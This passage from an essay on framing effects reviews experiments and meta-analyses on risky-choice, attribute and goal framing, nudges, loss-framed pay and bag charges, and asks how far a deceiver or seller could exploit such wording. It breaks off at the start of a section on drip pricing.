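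Herley's formula gives the same answer. When C is close to zero, as it is for spam, false leads cost almost nothing and the sender profits as long as anyone pays. The same is true of a subscription page that takes the payment automatically, so its owner has an incentive to keep whichever wording signs up the most people and none to repel doubtful customers.

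## Whether frames bias readers or inform them

The first two views lead to different predictions for an unambiguous version of the disease problem. If David Mandel is right that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, writing "exactly 200" should eliminate the framing effect. If the words "saved" and "die" shift people's reference point, as in prospect theory, adding "exactly" should make no difference.

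### Adding "exactly"

Mandel tested in 2014 whether framing effects depend on how people interpret the number in the sure option, in three experiments that Fisher (2020) describes in *Rationalising Framing Effects*. In the first, participants answered both versions of the disease problem. In the second, they answered one version of a similar problem about 600 people stranded in a war zone. Some read "exactly" before the number in the sure option and others read "at least". Mandel found large framing effects with "at least" and no statistically significant effect with "exactly". In the third experiment, he asked people how they understood the number, and only those who read it as "at least" showed a framing effect.

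Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, point out that Mandel's second experiment had too few people, only about 38 in each group. They repeated it with about 98 per group and found a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had also used "exactly" in a yearly classroom version of the disease problem, and the effect had appeared every time.

| Test | Wording | Chose sure option ("saved") | Chose sure option ("die") | Gap in points |
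|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel, second experiment | No extra word | 58% | 26% | 32 |
| Mandel, second experiment | "Exactly" | 59% | 43% | 16 |
| Simonsohn, two years of classes (250 people) | "Exactly" | 63% | 25% | 38 |

In Mandel's data, the word "exactly" cut the gap from 32 points to 16, but a drop of that size could easily be chance in groups so small (p = 0.293). The margin of error on the remaining gap is about 22 points either way, so the true gap could be zero or still the full 32 points.

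Mandel replied that his results don't differ significantly from those of Simmons and Nelson. That is true, but mostly because his sample was too small for most differences to reach significance. His better reply is that Simmons and Nelson's participants hardly responded to the difference between "exactly" and "at least", so some of them may have skipped over the word. Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) partly addressed this by using Mandel's "exactly" wording and adding instructions and questionnaires to make sure that people read the numbers as exact. Fisher reports that they still found a framing effect.

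Giving a reason for the number may prevent the framing effect better than adding the word "exactly". In 1996, Jou, Shanteau and Harris told people that the only cure came from a substance in living human organs, and that there was enough for 200 patients. The framing effect disappeared. With that explanation, nobody could suppose that a few more than 200 might survive.

### What people take a number to mean

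Mandel's idea has better support as a claim about how people read. Mandel and Kelly (2024), in *When Half Is at Least 50%*, ran three experiments with 2,088 people in all. In the first, participants read an intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians and estimated how many would survive. Those who read that half would probably survive expected 554 survivors on average, while those who read that half would probably die expected 465. When the forecast said it was unlikely that half would survive, the average fell to 424, and when it said it was unlikely that half would die, the average rose to 633. This pattern would be expected if people read "half" as "at least half", and in each experiment between 60% and 69% of participants gave estimates that fitted that reading.

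These people were slightly better with numbers than the others in the first experiment (r = 0.13) and no more likely to contradict themselves on questions about probability, so they weren't careless.

But when Mandel and Kelly asked people directly what "half" meant, about 40% chose "roughly half" and only 19% to 26% chose "at least half". The forecasts were also presented as uncertain, whereas people given the disease problem are told to assume the scientific estimates are exact. The experiments show that readers often don't treat a number as exact, but they are weaker evidence that this explains how people respond to the disease problem.

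Fisher also objects that an "at least" reading can itself be a mistake. Some linguists think number words literally mean "at least", and that listeners narrow this to "exactly" because a speaker who knew of a higher number would have given it. A reader who reasons this way about "exact scientific estimates" should settle on exactly 200. On the other hand, the figures are still estimates, and nobody has mentioned the other 400 people. Fisher leaves the question open, so even if Mandel's experiments had fully succeeded, they wouldn't have proved that the students chose rationally.

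### Fuzzy-trace theory

The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd proposed a different explanation in 1991. According to their fuzzy-trace theory, people take in both the exact numbers and the gist, or rough meaning, and base their choice on the simplest gist that distinguishes the options.

The gist of "200 people will be saved" is that some people will be saved. The gist of the gamble is that either some people will be saved or nobody will. Saving some people is possible under both options, so people compare saving some with saving nobody and prefer the sure programme. In the other version, the sure programme means that some people will die, and the gamble means that either some will die or nobody will. Nobody dying is better, so people prefer the gamble. They turn to the exact numbers only if the gist doesn't settle the choice.

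Fuzzy-trace theory is closer to the view that frames bias readers than to the view that frames inform them, because it holds that readers understand the message correctly and then ignore most of it. Prospect theory predicts that deleting the gamble's zero outcome (the two-thirds chance that nobody will be saved, or the one-third chance that nobody will die) won't change anyone's choice, but fuzzy-trace theory predicts that the framing effect will vanish, because the deletion removes the contrast between some and none. Deleting the other half of the gamble leaves only that contrast, which should make the effect larger.

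Kühberger and Tanner tested this in 2010 with 558 people, mostly in the United States and Germany, who chose between programmes for problems such as a fish disease and polluted water. Zhou, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,119 people in China and confirmed the main findings (*Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, 2021). DeKay included the same comparisons in a larger experiment with 1,697 American adults (*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, 2026). The table shows how often participants chose the gamble.

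| Description of the gamble | Kühberger and Tanner, gains | Kühberger and Tanner, losses | DeKay, gains | DeKay, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes (the usual version) | 30% | 61% | 24% | 48% |
| Zero outcome deleted | 52% | 48% | 37% | 30% |
| Only the zero outcome left | 23% | 78% | 11% | 82% |

Prospect theory fits the middle row poorly. The bottom row matters more for deception, because in DeKay's experiment the wording shifted 71 of every 100 choices even though none of it was false. One group read that the gamble had a given chance of saving nobody, and the other read that it had a given chance of nobody dying. Anyone could have worked out the outcome left unstated, but the choices suggest that many people didn't or gave it little weight.

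Besides fuzzy-trace theory, a simpler explanation from Tombu and Mandel (2015) also fits. They suggested that readers notice only whether a description mentions good outcomes, bad outcomes or both. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, turned this into a scoring rule. A description scores +1 if it mentions only good outcomes, −1 if it mentions only bad ones and 0 if it mentions both, and people prefer the option with the higher score. The gamble usually scores 0, while the sure option scores +1 in the gains version and −1 in the losses version, so the preference reverses. If the gamble's description mentions only the zero outcome, the gamble scores −1 against the sure option's +1 for gains, and the reverse for losses, so the effect should double. If the description leaves out the zero outcome, the two options tie.

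DeKay shows that the simplest form of Mandel's "at least" hypothesis makes the same predictions as this scoring rule. A reader who takes "200 people" to mean at least 200 can also take "a one-third probability" to mean at least one third. So although the deletion results are evidence against prospect theory, they don't show whether readers are making an inference or simply reacting to good and bad words.

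### Describing both outcomes in full

A full description of the options should show whether frames bias readers or inform them. In a 2001 experiment, Druckman worded the sure programme as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and the framing effect disappeared. Kühberger warns that this wording both supplied the missing number and put "saved" and "die" in the same sentence, so the result doesn't show which change removed the effect.

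DeKay's experiment tested the effect of wording when readers have all the numbers. One group read that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not be saved. Another read that 400 would die and 200 would not die. Both groups also saw both outcomes of the gamble. The gamble got 25.0% of the choices in the first group and 34.9% in the second, a gap of about 10 points. The gap was 24 points in the usual version, which gives only the first number in each pair.

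Earlier researchers had mostly found no framing effect with full descriptions, but they had typically tested fewer than 100 people. DeKay and Dou did find an effect, but only 97 people had read the full descriptions, so DeKay repeated the comparison with 477. The effect was significant in three of the four scenarios (a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire).

About 14 of the 24 points therefore seem to depend on what the description leaves out, and about 10 on the choice between "saved" and "die". An "at least" reading can't explain those 10 points, because the figures for the saved and the dead already add up to everyone at risk. The versions of fuzzy-trace theory that DeKay tested can't explain them either. The best explanation so far changes the scoring rule so that "400 people will not be saved" counts as less bad than "no people will be saved". It predicts a remaining effect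 39% as large as the usual one, close to the actual figure of about 42%. DeKay devised this change after the fact, but it also fitted the data from 2024.

Sensible inference may account for only some of the other 14 points. Some people may have made a reasonable guess about what the description left out, while others reacted to its mentioning only good news or only bad news. We can't tell from the experiment how many people did each.

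The second view has better evidence for attribute frames. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 2017 study in which people rated a basketball player who had either "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots". As usual, the first description produced higher ratings. A second group read one of the descriptions and guessed how well a typical player shoots, and those who read "made" guessed lower. The researchers then gave a third group these guesses and a full description of the player's record. This group's ratings differed similarly, although nobody had framed the player's record for them, so the inference alone was enough to produce the effect.

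### Who is susceptible

People who think hard or handle numbers well should mostly avoid framing effects if these are careless errors, but might show them more if they are clever inferences. Kühberger reviewed the evidence and found no consistent pattern in either direction. Questionnaires measuring how much people enjoy thinking, how far they trust their intuition and how open they are to changing their minds have produced only scattered significant results, and numeracy makes little difference.

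Age doesn't matter much either. A meta-analysis of 18 studies with more than 3,000 participants found that younger adults took somewhat more risks than older ones when the options were gains, but found no difference for losses. Small studies can easily miss a modest influence of personality, so Kühberger goes too far in treating the lack of conclusive evidence as evidence that there is none.

Framing effects seem to depend more on the situation than on the person. They have been smaller in some studies that made people deliberate, and researchers have generally expected them to be larger under time pressure. This fits the view that frames bias readers better than the view that frames inform them, though people who deliberate may also think of the outcome the message left out.

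Knowledge of the subject also helps. In the basketball study, people who knew the sport well were much less affected by "made" and "missed", presumably because they already knew what a normal player scores. The same people were as susceptible as everyone else to a frame about a medical treatment. A deceiver would therefore gain more by finding people who don't know what is normal for the product than by looking for gullible people in general. Even clever people are in this position when they first buy a pension or a funeral plan.

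### Why both are probably right

Each explanation fits some of the results, so the next step is to test whether different people choose in different ways. Huizenga and colleagues (2023) turned four theories of risky-choice framing into precise models and tested them against each other. According to Kühberger, most people's choices fitted a hybrid of several of these theories. A hybrid can fit more patterns than a pure theory can, so this finding might not be convincing alone. But DeKay's experiment also supports it, and Kühberger concludes that risky-choice framing has no single source.

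Those who think frames bias readers could reply that how people arrive at inconsistent choices doesn't matter if they later regard them as mistakes. Kahneman and Tversky said that people do, but McKenzie and colleagues note that the pair never published figures. In 1993, Deborah Frisch asked people who had chosen inconsistently in the disease problem whether the two versions deserved the same answer. 69% said yes in one experiment and 47% in another.

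McKenzie and colleagues found something similar with a slightly altered disease problem. About 20% of people changed their choice between versions, and on average these people considered the change reasonable (1.3 on a scale from −3 to 3). Reading arguments for and against consistency barely changed their minds. Some may just have been defending what they had already done, and a 2022 study using another method got rather different results. Even so, the claim that everyone wants to be consistent looks too strong.

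McKenzie and colleagues also think some people have no settled preference for the wording to distort. Someone might value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact figure in mind, and would make no mistake by either buying it or refusing it at $15. A frame that sways this person hasn't made them choose something worse by their own standards. The argument is weaker when choices combine, as in Tversky and Kahneman's paired bets, where people ended up with $10 less than they could have had, whatever happened.

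### What this means for deception

If frames inform readers, a speaker does wrong by using one to signal something they don't believe. Suppose an adviser tells a client that selling a failing fund now "keeps $2,000", which the client may understand as at least $2,000. If the adviser knows the amount is exactly $2,000 and wants the client to expect more, the adviser is paltering. The same words would be honest from an adviser who thought the client might get more.

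If frames bias readers, an adviser can do harm without signalling anything false. DeKay's results suggest that even when an adviser gives all the relevant information and clients understand it, the choice of verb could change the decisions of about 10 clients in every 100, including some who would have been better off with the other option. An adviser who chose the verb for that reason is arguably manipulating the client, while one who chose it without thinking about its effect has the same influence but has done nothing dishonest.

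Frames probably both bias readers and inform them, so asking customers what they took a message to mean will reveal only some of the harm. Their answers can show that they expected more than $2,000, but not that the wording biased people who understood every figure. Detecting that bias requires giving different wordings to similar groups of customers and comparing their choices. Often only the company that wrote the message can do this, and it may already have done so to find out which wording sells more.

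## How large the effects are once selective publication is allowed for

Anyone who can't test wording on a company's customers has to rely on published research, where publication bias inflates the average effect. Large studies that report every result avoid this problem, but there are few of them except on how risky choices are framed. For other kinds of framing, researchers have to correct the published averages, and each correction depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

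The table gives the best estimate for each kind of frame. The percentage points show how many people in every 100 would choose differently if choices split evenly overall.

| Kind of frame | Effect | Evidence | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choice, disease problem | d ≈ 0.60 (about 28 points) | Replications with 6,344 and 88,181 people | High |
| Risky choice, other versions | About 26 points on average | Over 100 studies, plus an experiment that varied the task | Direction reliable, size varies |
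| Attribute, attitudes to food | d = 0.82 | 25 studies of attitudes or intentions | Probably real, size uncertain |
| Attribute, intentions towards food | d = 0.05 (2 or 3 points) | The same 25 studies | Close to no effect |
| Goal | d ≈ 0.10 or less (at most 5 points) | Several meta-analyses and a test in 84 countries | Low, and the direction varies |
| Moral judgement | d = 0.22 to 0.50 (11 to 24 points) | 146 experiments, 49,564 people | Real, size disputed |

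### Risky choices

In 1998, Kühberger pooled more than 200 results from about 30,000 people and found an average effect of d = 0.31, or about 15 percentage points. Steiger and Kühberger (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Re-Appraisal of the Framing Effect*, corrected the same data for publication bias, and the estimate rose to 0.52. Such a correction should normally lower an average, but the method they used raised it.

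That method is p-curve, which psychologists Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons introduced in 2014. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect, and results with p-values below 0.05 count as significant. Replication Index's *P-Curve Does Not Detect P-Hacking* (2025) explains that all p-values are equally likely when there is no effect. A fifth of the significant p-values should therefore fall below 0.01, and another fifth between 0.04 and 0.05.

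A real effect makes very small p-values more common among the significant results. Suppose every study compares two groups of 50 people and the true effect is d = 0.39, which gives each study an even chance of a significant result. About 54% of the significant p-values will then be below 0.01, and about 7% between 0.04 and 0.05.

Researchers using p-curve take only the significant results and find the effect size that best explains the spread of the p-values, given each study's sample size. Since they ignore nonsignificant results, the estimate doesn't depend on how many of those went unpublished.

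P-curve can overestimate the average effect across all studies when the true effect varies between them. Suppose that 100 studies test a wording that does nothing and 100 test a wording with a true d of 0.6, again with 50 people per group. The average true effect across all 200 studies is 0.3. About 85 studies of the effective wording will get a significant result in the expected direction, compared with two or three of the ineffective one. The studies that enter the p-curve therefore have an average true effect of about 0.58, because almost all of them tested the effective wording.

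van Aert, Wicherts and van Assen (2016), in *Conducting Meta-Analyses Based on p Values*, conclude that p-curve overestimates effects when they vary moderately or more. They also warn of unpredictable errors if researchers have tried several analyses until one came out significant, a practice known as p-hacking.

P-curve's inventors replied on their blog, Data Colada, that these critics define its goal differently. The inventors want it to estimate the average for the studies it analyzes, and in their simulations it did this well even when effects varied. When those studies had an average 93% chance of a significant result, p-curve estimated 94%.

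Both sides can be right, because they are estimating different things. Steiger and Kühberger's 0.52 is the average effect in experiments that found one, so it is too high to predict the effect of an untested frame. Leaving out the studies with weak effects would raise the estimate whether or not other studies were missing, so the rise from 0.31 to 0.52 doesn't support Kühberger's conclusion that there was no publication bias. Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) points out that p-curve can't test for publication bias either.

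Large replications provide better evidence. Many Labs found d = 0.60 for the disease problem. In spring 2020, researchers gave the same problem to volunteers in a worldwide survey about COVID-19. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed 88,181 answers from 47 countries and found d = 0.69. Im and Chen (2022) used more than 100,000 answers from 49 countries in the same survey and reported an effect of 0.61.

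These two results differ mainly because the teams used different formulas. Rachev and colleagues converted an odds ratio into d. Im and Chen used Cohen's h, which compares two proportions directly:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

If 65% of people choose the sure programme with one wording and 35% with the other, Cohen's h is 0.61 and the odds-ratio method gives 0.68. Both teams therefore found a gap of about 30 percentage points. They used the same survey, so their results count as one replication.

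Rachev and colleagues expected a larger framing effect than Many Labs had found, because people were under more stress, and they did find one. Participants who were more worried about the coronavirus were also more affected by the wording, but the effect was only a few per cent larger for people whose worry was one standard deviation above average. This gives scammers little reason to think that frightened people are much easier to sway with framing, although the survey measured existing worries and didn't try to frighten anyone.

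Other samples give similar results. *Online panels in social science research* reports a gap of 33 points among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 27 points among people from another panel who had passed a screening test. In a 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem, 63% of people chose the sure option when it was a gain and 41% when it was a loss, a gap of 22 points.

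DeKay and colleagues (2022) tested whether the effect depends on the subject of the task (human lives, money, animals or crops), the amount at stake, the probabilities, the order of the options or the layout of the page. The effect averaged about 26 points and persisted across almost all of these changes. It was smaller, though still sizeable, when the probabilities were extreme, such as 1% or 99%. This matters for fraud because a dishonest investment offer is likely to present its profit as almost certain.

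The original gap of 50 points was therefore nearly twice the usual size. With about 150 students in each group, its margin of error was about 10 points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why it was so much larger than usual. Tversky and Kahneman's students may have been unusually susceptible, or this may be another case of a first study finding a larger effect than later ones.

### Attribute frames

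Attribute framing has had much less scrutiny. In 2023 Kühberger knew of only one meta-analysis, by Dolgopolova and colleagues (2021), which covered 76 results from 25 studies of food. Positive labels had an average effect of d = 0.47, but this average combines a large effect on attitudes to the food (0.82) with almost no effect on intentions (0.05).

An effect of 0.05 would change the decisions of only 2 or 3 people in every 100. One plausible reason that labels affect ratings more than intentions to buy is that someone rating a product has little to go on except the label, whereas someone deciding whether to buy it also considers price, habit and the rest of the meal. Some of the difference may also arise because the studies that measured intentions used different foods or weaker labels.

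Most of Keren's participants said they would buy from the butcher who advertised "75% lean" beef. But they were comparing two butchers with different labels, and a shopper at a single counter sees only one label. A seller whose rivals all write "lean" too can't expect the same advantage.

The figure of 0.82 may be too high because Kühberger did not correct it for publication bias. Only a very large correction would eliminate an effect of that size, though, and the basketball study described earlier also found that positive wording raised ratings. The more important uncertainty is whether better ratings lead to more sales.

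### Goal frames

Messages have about the same effect whether they stress the benefits of acting or the disadvantages of not acting. Meta-analyses by O'Keefe and Jensen in 2008 and 2009 found a difference of about d = 0.10, and Kühberger describes the effects in this literature as very small and mostly not significant. A study would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Smaller studies will often produce conflicting results even if the effect is real.

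Studies of framing disagree, including about whether positive or negative messages work better. In a review of research on sustainable shopping by Florence and colleagues (2022), 12 studies favoured positive messages and 10 favoured negative ones. Ainiwaer and colleagues (2021) pooled 24 randomised trials of messages about cancer. Messages about losses somewhat increased efforts to detect cancer in the short run, which fits the older experiment on breast self-examination. Neither messages about losses nor messages about gains changed people's attitudes or intentions.

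*In COVID-19 Health Messaging, Loss Framing Increases Anxiety* (Dorison, Lerner and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger test, in 84 countries. Messages about losses made people more anxious but had little or no effect on the other outcomes the researchers hoped to change. This is evidence against the idea that deceivers can easily use loss aversion to make people act. "Don't lose your chance" may feel more urgent than "take your chance", but there is little evidence that it persuades more people.

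### Moral judgements

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 people and found an average effect of d = 0.50. When they corrected for publication bias, it fell to 0.22, with a margin of error of 0.06.

McDonald and colleagues used a method called trim and fill to adjust for selective publication. Researchers first plot each study's effect against its precision. If no studies are missing, the large ones should cluster around the average and the small ones should scatter evenly on both sides of it. Here, few small studies had found weak effects, and a suspicious number of results lay just past the threshold for significance. McDonald and colleagues therefore added 93 imaginary studies to make the plot symmetrical and recalculated the average.

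The method assumes that the plot is lopsided because studies are missing. But small studies could also find larger effects for other reasons, such as stronger wording or closer supervision of participants.

There is also good reason to think 0.22 is too low. Of the 243 results that McDonald and colleagues compared by type of problem, 116 came from the original disease problem. If that problem's true effect is 0.60, as Many Labs found, and each result counts equally, the other 127 would have to average about −0.13 to bring the overall average to 0.22, which means frames would usually have to backfire. That is hard to believe, since 91 of those 127 came from modified versions of the disease problem, and their published average was 0.53.

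This also means only 36 results came from other moral questions, such as whether to let one person die in order to save several. The true average for this collection of studies is probably closer to 0.50 than to 0.22, but it mostly reflects the disease problem and doesn't measure how far careful wording could make a lie or a theft seem acceptable.

### The dispute over nudges

A nudge steers people by changing how options are presented, without removing any option or making it much more expensive. Some nudges change the wording, while others set a default or add a reminder. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 results from 212 publications and reported an average effect of d = 0.43. They calculated that the effect would be 0.31 if publication bias was moderate and 0.08 if it was severe, but they made 0.43 their headline result.

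Two groups of critics replied in the same journal. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) reports averages between −0.01 and 0.08 after trying three corrections. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of 0.04, or 0.11 using only the most precise result from each study. In a September 2026 post on the Replication Index blog, *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack defended many of the positive results.

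Each method makes a different assumption:

| Method | What researchers do | Main assumption | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Average the published results | Publication didn't depend on the result | 0.43 |
| Trim and fill | Add studies until the plot is symmetrical | A lopsided plot means missing studies | 0.08 |
| Adequately powered studies | Average only the studies large enough to detect a typical effect | Large and small studies test similar nudges | 0.07 |
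| Selection model | Estimate which results go unpublished and give those more weight | True effects follow a bell curve | −0.01 |
| Robust Bayesian meta-analysis | Combine several corrections, favouring those that fit the data best | At least one of them is roughly right | 0.04 |
| z-curve | Analyse only results in the predicted direction | Nudges that backfire are a separate question | 0.37 |

Maier and colleagues combined corrections for selective publication, including selection models and models that estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. Their overall result was inconclusive, because the data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as one above zero. They were more confident about nudges that only change the information people receive, which are the type most similar to changes in wording. After correction, the average effect of these nudges fell from 0.25 to zero,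 and the data fitted zero about 34 times better than an effect.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, argued that averaging such different studies makes no sense. The largest effect (d = 3.08) came from a cafeteria where people ate more pasta when served a bigger portion. The lowest result for food (−0.24) came from a menu that listed vegetarian dishes separately, which led fewer people to choose them. The menu study's researchers had predicted this, so Mertens and colleagues could just as reasonably have counted it as +0.24.

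Some of the 46 teenagers in another study received bedtime reminders. The reminders had no significant effect on sleep overall, but the meta-analysis included only the significant result for the 20 non-Hispanic white teenagers (d = 1.18).

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn also distrusted the corrections. Maier and colleagues' model estimated that nudges had zero effect on financial decisions, with no variation between nudges. If that were right, neither making one kind of car insurance the default nor reminding borrowers that they had promised to repay a loan would have any effect. Publication bias can also hide large effects, because few researchers test something obvious.

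In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues accepted that some nudges work and said they would now change their title to "No Overall Evidence". But they defended using averages with an analogy to restaurant ratings. Most people would trust a restaurant with 4.7 stars from 200 ratings more than one with 5 stars from two ratings, because they expect the 5-star score to fall as more ratings come in. By the same reasoning, they cut the estimated effect of the bedtime reminders from 1.18 to 0.07.

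This is a sensible way to treat a surprising result from 20 people. But the size of the cut depends on which other studies researchers compare it with, and the two sides disagreed about which to use.

Schimmack objects mainly to the critics' assumption that the effects of nudges follow a bell curve. About 91% of the results in Mertens and colleagues' data were positive, yet the critics' models implied that almost as many nudges backfire as work. A bell curve centred near zero has a negative half, so the models treated the missing negative results as unpublished. Schimmack suggests that most nudges might instead have a small effect in the predicted direction while a few have a large one. It isn't possible to tell from the published results which explanation is right.

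Schimmack then calculated the average for only the effects that went in the predicted direction. It was 0.26 in Maier and colleagues' model and 0.44 in a selection model like the one Szaszi and colleagues used. The z-curve method, which doesn't assume that effects follow a bell curve, gave 0.37, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.60. Schimmack also estimated that about 72% of the significant positive results would be significant again if researchers repeated the studies exactly.

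Schimmack is right that the near-zero averages depend heavily on the bell curve. But the average of the positive effects alone doesn't show that nudges generally work, since it would be above zero even if half of all nudges backfired. Anyone choosing an untested nudge also has to consider the chance that it will backfire.

Later reviews haven't settled the matter. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies, that found an average effect of 0.27. One correction for publication bias left it at 0.29, while a correction for the tendency of small studies to find larger effects reduced it to 0.004. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses of nudges, financial incentives and training. Its average fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction, with a lot of unexplained variation.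 These estimates depend so much on the method that quoting a single number for the effect of nudges would be misleading.

### What a deceiver could rely on

Risky-choice framing is the most dependable of these effects. A deceiver who describes a sure option and a gamble as losses instead of gains can expect about a quarter of people to choose differently, at least on a questionnaire and if nobody gives them the other description. The effect depends on which outcomes a description mentions and can reverse, as DeKay and Dou found.

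A flattering label will probably improve people's opinion of a product, but a seller can't count on it to increase sales. Changing only whether an appeal to act describes gains or losses is even less dependable.

Evidence is mixed on whether telling people what others do influences them. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* found a small average effect across 89 studies of messages that tried to improve people's health by telling them how others behave, but the effect disappeared after correction for selective publication. Luguri and Strahilevitz found a moderate effect when a sign-up screen told people how many others had accepted the offer. Both findings could be correct, because accepting an offer takes one click and a health habit takes repeated effort. The published gains from disrupt-then-reframe are probably too high, since they come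 from small studies.

A company that can test many messages and keep the best one can achieve a much larger effect than these averages suggest. In Maier and colleagues' corrected model, the effects of nudges average only 0.04 but have a standard deviation of about 0.32. If those effects follow a bell curve and a company tries ten nudges at random, the best will have a true effect of about 0.53 on average. The company would need large tests to identify it, because the nudge that scores highest in a small test may have done so by chance.

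## Whether the effects hold in real sales, scams and campaigns

Most of the experiments behind these averages asked people what they would do, with nothing at stake. In real life, people have bills to pay and other messages to read, and acting on a message takes time or money. Trials under those conditions mostly find much smaller effects, though a few find very large ones.

### Government letters and emails

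The largest collection of such trials comes from nudge units, teams that use behavioural research to improve official letters, emails and forms. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) gathered the randomised trials that two of the largest American units had run since 2015. The 126 trials covered 23 million people and tested messages that asked them, for example, to pay an overdue sewer bill or get a vaccination. The units kept a record of every trial whatever its result, so selective publication couldn't distort the average effect.

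On average, nudges raised the share of people who took the requested action by 1.4 percentage points. The average was 8.7 points in 26 comparable trials from academic journals. Some details in the table come from the 2020 version of DellaVigna and Linos's paper, which breaks the results down further.

| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| People | about 505,000 | over 23 million |
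| Median number of people who got each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Average effect | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Median effect | 4.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Average effect of framing and formatting nudges | 13.5 points | 1.7 points |

DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap between the two averages, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points. For example, suppose a message truly raises the response rate from 17.3% (about the average in the government trials) to 18.7%, and a researcher tests it on two groups of 484 people each. The result will be statistically significant only if the measured rise is at least 4.8 points, more than three times the true rise. If journals accept only significant results, every published success for this message will greatly overestimate its effect. The researcher would need about 11,800 people in each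 group to have an 80% chance of detecting the true effect.

Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges. The academic researchers often approached people in person, whereas the nudge units nearly always wrote to them.

The figures for framing and formatting need careful reading because the category is broad and many of the messages changed several things at once. The category includes the subject line of an email about loan forgiveness, a red "Pay Now" logo on a letter about sewer bills and, among the journal studies, the order of dishes in a buffet. In the supplement to the published paper, DellaVigna and Linos report that government nudges with new framing or formatting did no better on average than those without it.

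The supplement also provides evidence on the dispute over the average effect of nudges, in which some of the correction models implied that nearly as many nudges backfire as work. Of 241 government nudges, 195 moved people in the intended direction and 46 the other way. Of these, 116 successes and 13 backfires were statistically significant. Small benefits therefore seem to be the norm, at least for messages that professionals have chosen to test.

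People who know the published research tend to expect larger effects than the government trials found. DellaVigna and Linos asked 237 people, many of them academics, to predict the average effect in those trials. The median guess was 4 points, while those who worked in nudge units guessed about 2, which was much closer.

A deceiver might do better than 1.4 points, because civil servants can't invent a prize or threaten someone with arrest. But that advantage would come from lying about the facts, as in the fourth view. The government trials are still a good guide to how much better wording helps an honest message.

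### Bonuses described as losses

Pay provides a cleaner test of framing, because an employer can tell workers either that they will earn a $100 bonus if they meet a target, or that they have a $100 bonus and will lose it if they miss the target. If losses weigh more heavily than gains, the second description should make people work harder.

*A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity* (2022) pooled the experiments on whether describing a bonus as a loss makes workers more productive. This framing raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations in laboratory experiments but by only 0.02 in field experiments, which is too little for most employers to notice.

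One explanation is that laboratories are a poor model of workplaces. The researchers doubt this because they found signs of publication bias in the laboratory studies. They also ran a new laboratory experiment that avoided some earlier design problems, and it produced an effect of only 0.12. If they are right, the true effect was probably always small.

Most workers in the new experiment preferred the contract that described the bonus as a gain. The rise in productivity was detectable only among the roughly 20% who preferred the contract that described it as a loss. An employer who imposes loss-framed pay on everyone may therefore annoy most of the staff without making them more productive.

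### A charge for bags and a bonus for bringing them

The best-known field evidence for loss aversion in shopping comes from *Can Small Incentives Have Large Effects?* (Homonoff, 2018). In January 2012, Montgomery County, Maryland, began requiring shops to charge 5 cents for each disposable bag. Some supermarkets in the area already gave customers 5 cents for each reusable bag they brought. Under either policy, bringing a bag leaves a customer 5 cents better off than taking a disposable one, much as paying cash saves the same amount whether a shop advertises a cash discount or a card surcharge.

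Researchers stood at supermarket exits and recorded which bags more than 16,000 customers were using. Before Montgomery County introduced a charge for disposable bags, 82% of customers there used at least one. The charge cut this share by 42 percentage points, relative to the change in neighbouring areas over the same months. A bonus for bringing reusable bags had almost no effect. In shops that offered it, 82% of customers used disposable bags, compared with 84% in shops with neither policy.

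Some of this difference arose because more people knew about the charge, not because people respond differently to losses and gains. Nearly everyone (98%) knew about the charge, while only 52% of customers in shops that offered the bonus knew about it. After adjusting for this, Homonoff estimates that the charge raised the use of reusable bags by 33 percentage points and the bonus by about 6. The bonus was also not assigned to shops at random, but this presumably made it look more effective than it was, because customers who already carried their own bags would prefer shops that rewarded them.

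For loss aversion alone to explain the remaining difference, customers would have to weigh a loss about 5.3 times as heavily as a gain. Tversky and Kahneman estimated 2.25 times. Homonoff concludes that something else probably contributed. Customers may have disliked paying for something that used to be free, or taken the law as a sign that using disposable bags was wrong, although a survey found no clear change in their attitudes.

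The study is good evidence that a tiny new charge can change behaviour. It is weaker evidence about wording, because it compared two policies, one of which was a law that newspapers had covered for weeks. A shop that only renames a discount would probably see a change much smaller than 40 points.

### Fees that appear at the checkout

If people react so strongly to a charge they can see, sellers have a reason to hide charges until late in the purchase, a practice called drip pricing. The largest experiment on it took place on StubHub, a website where people resell concert and sports tickets. In *Price Salience and Product Choice*, Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed what happened when the company varied how early customers saw its fees, which were about 15% of the ticket price.

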